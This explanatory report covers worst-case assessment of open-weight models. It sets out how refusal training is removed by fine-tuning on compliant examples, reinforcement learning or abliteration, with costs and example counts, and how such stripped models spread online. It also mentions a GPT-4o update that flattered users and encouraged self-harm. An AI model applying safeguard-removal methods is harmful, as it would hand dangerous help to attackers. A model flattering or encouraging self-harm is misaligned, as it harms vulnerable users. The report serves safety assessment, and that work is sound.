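# Worst-case assessment of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning

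## Why test a modified model instead of the one that is released?

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers the developer controls. Before releasing a strong model of either kind, many developers test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The tested version of a closed model is more or less the one the public will use. But anyone with the means can retrain an open-weight model after release, so people may use a version that differs from the one tested, and the developer will usually never see it.

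In a worst-case assessment, assessors try to learn how dangerous a model could become before an attacker finds out. They retrain the model the way a hostile user might, then measure how dangerous the modified version is. This retraining is called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and it is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests or become more capable of harm. Assessors do it in-house and do not share the resulting model.

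### What a download contains

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Whatever the model has learned is in its weights, which are stored as numbers in a file. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file takes up 60.8 GiB and the model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 240 years on one chip, but copying it takes only as long as a large download.

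People like open weights because running and adapting a model takes far fewer resources than training one. A hospital or university that could never have trained such a model can run it on its own machines and adapt it to its own work without sending data to anyone. This also makes it possible for malicious users to fine-tune the model to cause harm.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally includes the code and data needed to rebuild a system from scratch, which most "open" AI releases leave out. The omission hardly limits misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model. Licence terms can forbid harmful uses, but they are hard to enforce. The paper cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit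 ban in the licence.

The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which at the time of writing had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. If OpenAI published a corrected gpt-oss, nobody would have to install it. Deleting the model from Hugging Face would deter many casual users, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies and could upload them elsewhere.

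Releasing the weights also prevents the developer from monitoring how the model is used. Requests to a closed model go through the developer's servers, so the developer can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. The developer receives no data from a copy on someone else's computer. It can ship filters with the weights, which helps honest businesses, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. A user can simply not run them, which leaves only the safeguards in the weights themselves.

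### Where ability comes from, and where refusals come from

Models acquire their skills in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous body of text (trillions of fragments for gpt-oss). This takes weeks or months on very large numbers of processors and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to requests.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small amount of chosen data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the output it wants, and training adjusts the weights to make similar output more likely. For example, a developer might train a general model on a large set of radiological images this way. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without examples to copy, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring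 kinds more likely. This suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, coding, and hacking exercises with a clear condition for success.

Fine-tuning also doesn't have to change every weight. Partial fine-tuning methods, the best known being low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model's calculations, often fewer than a hundredth as many as there are original weights. This needs far less memory than full training, so someone who rents a little hardware can alter a model that cost millions to make.

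Models learn to refuse during this later training. Developers show the model examples of declining harmful requests, or reward it for declining, until it does so reliably. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. By then the model has learned most of what it knows. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that core knowledge comes mainly from pre-training, and that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

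When a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the refusal is a learned response to that type of question, trained on top of whatever the model had already learned about pathogens. Undoing the response doesn't require teaching the model any biology. Rewarding answers instead of refusals is enough. OpenAI did this to its own model and reports that the approach "can be highly effective". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards are already in circulation. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training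 while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by filtering the pre-training data, as OpenAI did to some extent for gpt-oss with hazardous biosecurity knowledge. If the filtering works, the model may have little of that ability even without its refusals. But the released model's refusals look the same whether or not the filtering worked, so testers have to remove them to find out.

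### What a refusal rate measures

Developers have long used refusal rates as the main evidence of safety in model cards, the documents they publish alongside a model. The gpt-oss card reports many of these rates, and they are good. The larger model's output was acceptable for 96.7% to 100% of OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, depending on the category. When the testers wrapped requests in known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), the figures were 97.9% to 99.3%. On a harder set of long, realistic conversations, the score for non-violent illicit requests fell to 69.2%. Another language model graded the outputs in each test.

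The released model's refusal rate indicates what an ordinary person will get by asking, so it matters to a business that wants to offer gpt-oss to its customers. It is close to useless for estimating what a determined attacker could get, because an attacker can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. For example, two models might both refuse every question about weaponising a virus, though one has an expert's command of the subject and the other would produce confident nonsense. Both would have a refusal rate of 100%, but only the expert model would be dangerous once the refusals were removed.

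Developers also test the released model directly on virology or hacking questions, which is better than only checking whether it refuses. One weakness of this method is that graders mark refusals as wrong answers, so a model that refuses can look less capable than it is. AISI ran into a mild case with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which declined some of the cybersecurity tasks, mostly ones involving reverse engineering. A few repeat attempts got past the refusals, but a model that refused more consistently would have scored too low.

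The larger gap in testing only the released model is that an attacker can add abilities it never had, by training it on material from the field or connecting it to better tools. Open weights are useful to honest people for the same reason. OpenAI says a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. The scope of the assessment then depends on what counts as reasonable. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that developers of open-weight models need additional testing beyond the methods they would use for a closed one.

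### The four steps of an assessment

Studies differ a good deal in the details, but a full worst-case assessment has four steps.

1. Choose an attacker. The assessors decide how much skill, money, data and computing power to assume. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a technically able adversary with strong training infrastructure, a large computing budget and the means to collect specialist data. Somebody with one gaming PC would get much less out of the same model, so a "worst case" is always the worst case for a particular sort of attacker.

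2. Remove the refusals. The assessors train or otherwise alter the model until it answers everything, which gives them a helpful-only model. From here on, a wrong answer is at least a real attempt at a right one.

3. Raise ability in one field. This is domain training: fine-tuning on data, tasks and tools from, say, biology or cybersecurity. It belongs to the wider business of capability elicitation, which covers all the work of getting a model's best performance on a task. Besides training, that can mean better prompts, repeated attempts, or a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task.

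4. Compare the result with baselines. A score of 60% on a set of virology questions means nothing by itself. It starts to mean something next to the scores of human experts, of closed models, and of open-weight models that people can already download, because the risk a release adds (marginal risk) can be much smaller than the risk the model poses in itself (absolute risk).

Choosing the attacker is a judgement call and removing refusals is mostly routine, but an assessment can easily go wrong unnoticed when raising the model's ability, because there is no natural point at which to stop. If the modified model does something dangerous, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, the ability may be out of reach, or the assessors may have trained it badly. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below the company's danger threshold even after such training is weaker evidence because it rests on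 this kind of failure.

### The line the model has to stay below

That danger line is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or restricts release. Several companies have published thresholds. The gpt-oss assessment used those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which addresses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The most relevant level here is "High".

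In biology, a model is rated High if it can give meaningful help that enables a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the novice could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so the models people can already download today do not count towards the baseline.

Under the framework, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

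OpenAI sets indicative scores on a range of tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and decides whether a model meets either definition. This takes judgment because no test score is equivalent to "a novice could now make a weapon".

OpenAI can still sell a closed model that reaches High if it first adds sufficient safeguards against misuse. But the safeguards developers rely on most (filters, monitoring and account bans) don't apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The framework also requires security controls at High, which make little sense for weights the developer intends to give away. In practice, reaching High comes close to ruling out the release of a model's weights, unless someone finds a safeguard that can be built into the weights and withstands tampering.

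The level above High is "Critical", which in cybersecurity includes finding and developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a closed model it was preparing to release.

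### How far behind open-weight models are

Worst-case testing is urgent because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between closed models first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI had found that the lag since January averaged four months on its index of general capability.

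In cybersecurity, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On long simulated attacks against a whole network, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch) estimated the lag in its title for the successor model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the gap has started to grow again.

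Open-weight models may now lag closed ones by more than 93 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to imitate. The same article lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on a widely used index and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. That gap could still be consistent with a lag of about 93 days, because a lag in days measures how long ago the closed models were at the same level, and when they are improving quickly, a short lag can go with a wide gap in points.

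A model that is a few months behind the frontier can also still do harm. A report of 29 October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. They did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. If Barry's lag of six or seven months is counted from OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August 2026, that time runs out in February or March 2027, but this calculation is naive. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the big jumps that closed models made in 2026. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026),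 a joint evaluation by AISI and the US government's testing centre, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent closed models.

The real window may be shorter, though. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. An attacker with the weights and a few months to work on them has good reason to make that effort.

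## Which attackers should the test imitate?

"Worst case" only has a meaning for an attacker between two extremes, and only after assessors have fixed that attacker's money, computing power, machine-learning skill, domain knowledge, data and time. At one extreme, an attacker with unlimited money and talent could ignore gpt-oss and train a better model from scratch. The worst case would then be the same for every open-weight model, and assessors would learn nothing about the weights they were considering releasing. At the other extreme, someone who can only type questions into a chat window gets the released model with its refusals intact, so there is no modified version to test.

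Assumptions about the attacker affect a model's score. For example, a test can count a problem as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts, or at least once in a hundred. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, asks which limit better fits the time and money an attacker has. If two developers choose different limits, their scores can look comparable when they aren't. Zhang concludes that nobody can reliably interpret a result without knowing which attacker the assessors had in mind.

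Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by April 2026. Magic, a coding start-up, was unusually specific in its policy on cyberattacks, which described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Others described the attacker only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open-weight models, had published almost nothing on the subject.

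### What OpenAI assumed

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, describes a single attacker, the skilled, well-equipped adversary introduced earlier. This attacker has a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, and can do a lot of further training on an existing model but cannot train one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

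That last condition matters most, because an attacker who could build an equivalent of gpt-oss would have little need for OpenAI's model. But the condition isn't clear-cut. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train the larger gpt-oss model would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. Developing such a model costs more than that, since the developer must also pay for failed experiments, data and skilled staff. Still, the assumed attacker seems to be limited more by a lack of expertise than by a lack of processors.

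OpenAI's testers were stronger than the attacker they were imitating in some ways and weaker in others. They used the company's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods, the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models, and some datasets that no outsider has. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tools were basic and their data fairly small-scale. A patient attacker could improve on both, and the paper sets no limit on the attacker's time.

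This attacker also does not match the danger threshold. OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, but a team with a million dollars of compute and its own training infrastructure is far from a novice. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they treat this as helpful for estimating the upper bound on the risk. This makes sense if someone else can train the model and give it to the novice.

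METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and asked the company to clarify what compute, skill and data it assumed low-resource attackers would have. The published threat model describes only a well-resourced attacker, but METR counted the request as met.

### Four tiers of attacker

The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, have published a broader scheme. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four types of actor:

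- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They run models with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks or other ready-made ways around refusals.
- Skilled developers have a single server and use public tools for partial fine-tuning and model editing.
- Professional teams have the engineers to fine-tune the whole model, build scaffolds and optimise the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have technical expertise and proprietary data, with money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

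The tiers have no dollar amounts or deadlines, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a given group is a professional team. OpenAI's attacker would fall between the top two tiers, because it has more infrastructure than a typical professional team needs but cannot do what OpenAI did.

Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, which is a stricter standard than OpenAI's. An actor with a developer's resources could presumably train its own model, so the release might add little, though it might still save that actor months of work and a lot of money. The tiers don't specify whether a test should count that saving as a marginal risk of the release.

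### Six separate scores

Ranking attackers on a single scale also assumes that skill, money and knowledge rise together. Zhang instead scores six attributes separately: technical sophistication (what the attacker can do with AI models), prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each has five levels, except operational infrastructure, which has four.

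The levels for money and time draw on records of real attacks, and the others mainly on existing theories and classifications. The financial bands run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang puts OpenAI's kind of malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million band, so the attacker OpenAI imitates could spend more on computing than the September 11 attackers spent in total. Some attackers, such as Aum Shinrikyo, have had budgets that large, but they are rare.

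One of Zhang's completed profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone. The researcher gets three out of five for domain knowledge, because graduate training is enough to plan an approach but does not provide practised expertise. They get two out of four for infrastructure, because they have shared access to a university laboratory. Organisation and money both get the lowest rating, at one person and less than $1,000. The time horizon is one to six months, the second-longest band.

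Zhang infers from these scores that a model would help the researcher little as a source of facts. It could help more as a collaborator on planning and logistics. A test for this attacker should therefore favour multi-step planning tasks over knowledge questions, and any human participants should be PhD-level scientists rather than second-year undergraduates. A test that imitated novices would be quite different, even for the same kind of weapon.

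The score for technical sophistication doesn't fit the description, though. Zhang gives the researcher two out of five, which means someone who can set up and run a model independently. But the text describes a person with minimal experience beyond consumer chat services, which would be a one. The difference would hardly matter with a closed model, but with an open-weight model it determines whether the researcher can run a modified download at home or has to use whatever a website offers. Changing the weights takes a score of four, so a test of this person acting alone would involve no malicious fine-tuning at either score.

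The six attributes allow 12,500 profiles, and Zhang doesn't rank them by importance. Filling in a profile forces assessors to state their assumptions, but they still have to choose which attackers to worry about.

| | Wallace and colleagues (OpenAI) | Tse and colleagues (Concordia AI and Z.ai) | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One attacker | Four tiers | Six attributes, scored separately |
| Money | Seven figures in dollars, for processor time | No amounts; comparable to a developer's in the top tier | Five bands, from under $1,000 to over $10 million |
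| Computing power | Strong reinforcement learning infrastructure | From whatever a user has, through one server, to a developer's resources | Part of infrastructure and money |
| Machine-learning skill | Can do substantial further training, but cannot build the model from scratch | From using ready-made tools to a developer's expertise | Five levels, from writing prompts to breakthrough research |
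| Field knowledge | Not stated, apart from the ability to collect field data | Not stated | Five levels, from none to mastery |
| Data | Can collect specialist data | Proprietary data in the top tier | No separate score |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Five bands, from under a day to over six months |

Data is the least settled of these. Wallace and colleagues say that collecting data for advanced abilities takes careful work by experts in the field. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data holds attackers back. The two views are compatible if removing refusals is treated separately from domain training. Removing refusals takes little data, and none of it has to contain expert knowledge. Domain training needs material that teaches the model something, and a novice may not be able to tell good material from bad.

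### How a modified model spreads

Open weights make the tiers harder to assess because attackers can use each other's work. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version, which ordinary users can then download and run. Tse and colleagues argue that this interaction matters more than any single tier. An assessor can't call a model safe in the hands of ordinary users just because they don't know how to modify it, since they only need to find a copy that someone else has modified.

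Such copies are easy to find. The Financial Times reported on 25 May 2026 that people had used one refusal-removal tool to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total (the story ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). Both figures come from the tool's creator, and there may be far fewer users than downloads, since one person or program can download a model many times.

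*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in the story that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist and now takes a laptop costing about $400. If he is right, many ordinary users could soon abliterate models without a skilled developer's help.

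*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (the site's project pages) connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models. Another 8,164, about two-thirds of the total, held compressed copies, which usually need less memory to run, so redistribution lowers the hardware requirement as well as the skill needed. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets. The study also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that include or recommend such a model, so some users won't have to look for one.

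These totals are a poor guide to growth because the two academic studies used different search methods and categories, and NPR counted only one technique. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face a year before the count of 12,360, which would suggest almost no growth, while NPR's figures suggest a tenfold increase in two years. The counts do establish that modified models are plentiful and that Hugging Face, the main host, does little to mark them. The 2025 study found that the site had flagged only about one in six.

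These counts are also mostly of models with their refusals removed. They aren't evidence that anyone has spent a million dollars training a model for biological attacks and then put it online, and an attacker who did might well prefer to keep the model private. Redistribution therefore gives assessors a strong reason to assume that a novice can get a helpful-only model, but a weaker reason to assume that the novice can get one with expensive domain training.

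### Attackers who fall between the tiers

Costly domain training may be most likely to reach a novice through an honest company. Suppose a biology start-up retrains an open-weight model to make it better at laboratory work and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The company has a commercial reason to pay for specialist data and training, and no reason to hide the result. Somebody else can then remove the model's refusals cheaply, so no single person needs both the money for the training and the intent to cause harm.

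Wallace and colleagues mention that fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. But METR, in a footnote to its review, gives almost exactly this start-up as an example outside OpenAI's threat model. The start-up is excluded because of its resources, not its motives. A company with roughly the assumed attacker's budget and skills should produce a model no more dangerous than the one OpenAI built in-house, provided that OpenAI trained its version well. A company with $50 million and years of private laboratory records could go further, and the gpt-oss tests don't show how much further. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for the result.

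A state programme may have laboratories, specialists, money and years to spend, yet lack people who can train a frontier model. Tse and colleagues' tiers have no obvious place for such a programme, but Zhang's separate scores can describe it as near the top in everything except technical sophistication. A new open-weight release could give such a state the one important capability it lacks, while adding little beyond convenience for a state that can already train frontier models.

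OpenAI's tests don't cover state attackers well, because the High threshold in biology is about novices. Help that greatly improves a novice's chances may be useless to a weapons scientist, and vice versa. Other developers do consider states. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If an open-weight model offered similar help, a test designed around a novice's needs could miss it.

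The last difficult case is a novice who can download a very large model but can't run it. The larger gpt-oss model needs one 80 GB processor, which Zhang says costs roughly $40,000. A model with a trillion weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, would take up about 520 GiB if stored as compactly as gpt-oss. It would need around eight of those processors, which would cost about $320,000, not counting the rest of the machine. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

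This is less reassuring if the novice can rent processors. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, $1,000 would pay for eight of them for about 60 hours. Getting a trillion-weight model to run across eight processors takes some skill, but a more capable person could set it up and sell access. The novice, much like the user of a closed model, would then depend on a service whose operator can read the requests and whose suppliers can shut it down. Defenders would regain some control, but only while dangerous abilities require very large models. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

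## What does removing a model's refusals reveal?

Removing a model's refusals, which isn't meant to add any skill, shows assessors how much skill the model already had. They can't tell this from an ordinary test score if the model refused many of the questions.

### Two numbers behind one score

If refusals score zero, a model's score on a test is the product of two numbers:

observed score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answered

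In a hypothetical virology test of 100 questions, the released model answers ten and gets six right, so it scores 6% overall, with 60% accuracy on the questions it answers. After assessors remove its refusals, the model answers all 100 questions and gets 57 right. Its accuracy falls slightly, from 60% to 57%, but its score rises from 6% to 57%, more than nine times higher.

The assessors could learn very little from the original 6% score because the model refused 90 questions. Without its refusals, it might have answered all of them correctly or none, so its real score could have been anywhere from 6% to 96%. Removing the refusals lets the assessors measure that score directly.

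An assessor can't reliably predict the altered model's score by applying the 60% accuracy to the whole test, because the ten answered questions are not a random sample. Safety training targets the most dangerous questions, so the ones that get an answer may be textbook material that any biology student knows. If the altered model got only 18 of the other 90 right, it would score 24%. The 60% figure could also be too low, if the model refuses mostly on subjects that its training data happened to cover well.

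The drop from 60% to 57% is ambiguous too. The alteration may have damaged the model, or the 90 refused questions may have been harder. Testing the altered model again on the original ten questions would help show which, though ten is a small sample.

### How little it takes

Researchers have known since 2023 that refusals are easy to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and a small chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it 330 different harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the outputs for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

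Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs got the top score for harmfulness. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, 88.8% did. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty, and using a hundred made no further difference. The safety training that this fine-tuning undid had used thousands or even millions of examples.

Harmless training data also weakened refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of outputs given the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on new material may erase some of a model's safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against training for harmlessness.

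Other teams got similar results at the time. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a much larger Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, for under $200 in computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to undo a model's safety training. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service.

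The experiments by Qi and colleagues measured how often the models complied, which is the share of questions answered in the formula, but not how accurate the answers were. GPT-4 scored each output on whether it broke the developers' usage policies, so a confident, wrong answer could still get the top score.

### What removal costs, and what it damages

Assessors have three broad ways to remove refusals.

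- Supervised fine-tuning on compliant answers takes few examples and little computing power, but it can make the model's other answers worse.
- Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, usually costs the most, because the model has to write a great many answers and a grader has to score them. The damage depends on the grader, since rewarding compliance alone could produce a model that is agreeable and wrong.
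- Direct editing, or abliteration, suppresses an internal pattern that goes with refusing. This needs no training, so it is the cheapest method, and it often does the least damage.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI compared supervised fine-tuning with direct editing on Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. To check for damage, they asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the answers. The Llama model with eight billion weights scored 93% before any changes, 92% after direct editing and 70% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Larger models lost less from this kind of fine-tuning. The biggest Llama model, with 405 billion weights, fell from 97% to 92%.

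A multiple-choice test of biology knowledge did not detect this damage. The eight-billion-weight model scored 73% both before and after fine-tuning, so an assessor who relied on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning did no harm, even though the model had become noticeably worse at answering in its own words.

Direct editing failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the team could not make a good edited version of the largest Llama model. An assessor who tries only one method may therefore conclude that a model is safe when the method failed to remove its refusals.

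### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. Measuring it directly would require a test made up of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and note that publishing one could be a security risk. Instead, they measured the two parts of the formula on separate sets of questions.

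They measured the share of questions answered using 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which they wrote with the help of a language model. A second language model judged whether each response complied. They measured accuracy using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless but cover related knowledge. They counted the option, out of four, that the tested model rated most probable as its answer, even if it would otherwise have refused, so a refusal could not count as a mistake. Then they multiplied the share answered by the accuracy.

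The table shows the biology results for Llama before and after fine-tuning on 51 examples of compliance. The last two columns come from multiplying the study's rounded percentages.

| Llama model | Dangerous questions answered | Accuracy on harmless questions | Product | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1 billion weights | 2% → 58% | 57% → 57% | 1 → 33 | 32 |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 3% → 70% | 66% → 67% | 2 → 47 | 45 |
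| 3.1, 8 billion | 0% → 73% | 73% → 73% | 0 → 53 | 53 |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 39% → 81% | 83% → 82% | 32 → 66 | 34 |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 18% → 78% | 82% → 82% | 15 → 64 | 49 |
| 3.1, 405 billion | 3% → 80% | 85% → 85% | 3 → 68 | 65 |

With their refusals intact, the smallest and largest models score 1 and 3, so they look almost equally safe. After fine-tuning, they score 33 and 68. The safety training had hidden most of this difference without removing the models' knowledge, since accuracy hardly changed in any of them.

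Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. The largest model does have a wider gap than the smallest, but both 70-billion-weight models have a smaller gap than the one with eight billion, because they refused less to begin with. The study's charts leave out the Llama 3.1 70-billion model, which breaks the pattern most. A developer could shrink the gap by releasing a model that refuses less, without making anyone safer. The score after refusals are removed is a better guide to the danger, and in the table it rises with every increase in size.

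The difference in knowledge is smaller than even that rise suggests. If fine-tuning had removed every refusal, the product would equal the accuracy, and the scores would run from 57 to 85 instead of 33 to 68. The smaller models score low partly because fine-tuning removed fewer of their refusals. After the team used direct editing on the eight-billion-weight model, the model answered 98% of the dangerous questions and its product rose to 73, higher than that of the fine-tuned 405-billion-weight model.

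The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, is a clear exception. It answered 74% of the dangerous biology questions as released, so there was little refusal to remove. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples reduced that share to 51% and its accuracy from 51% to 45%, which gives a safety gap of about minus 15. The two largest Qwen models had gaps of around 60. Much of the increase came from the larger models refusing far more often before fine-tuning.

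The team also repeated Qi and colleagues' experiment with harmless data, using a dataset in which many of the answers were refusals. After training on 50 of these examples, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered 74% of the dangerous biology questions, about the same as after training on harmful examples. With 1,000 examples it answered 86%.

The product is only a rough measure of danger. It multiplies willingness to answer dangerous questions by accuracy on mostly harmless ones, so it relies on accuracy carrying over from one kind of question to another, which the virology example gave reason to doubt. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions. Guessing also inflates it, because each WMDP question has four options and a model that knew nothing but answered everything would score about 25.

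The two model families date from 2024 and had fairly basic safety training, so the exact figures don't carry over to the much stronger open-weight models of 2026. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the safety gap before training a model, when they are still choosing its size, and cite the evidence that the gap grows with scale. The results after refusals are removed are a sounder basis for that choice than the gap.

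### What a careful assessor reports

Assessors should report the refusal rate before and after removal, using the same questions and grader. If an altered model still refuses 20% of the questions and scores 48%, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, and readers can't tell this from the 48% alone.

The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Some outputs decline a request but offer general advice on the subject. The grader in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts these as refusals if they leave out the harmful information. The grader in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) doesn't count them if the advice addresses the request.

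Whether vague advice counts as a refusal can change a model's apparent accuracy a lot. Suppose a model flatly refuses 50 out of 100 questions, gives vague advice on 20 and makes a real attempt at 30, of which it gets 18 right. If vague advice counts as a refusal, the model answers 30% of the questions with 60% accuracy. If it counts as an answer, the model answers 50% with 36% accuracy. The overall score is 18% in both cases, but the first method makes the model look much more knowledgeable.

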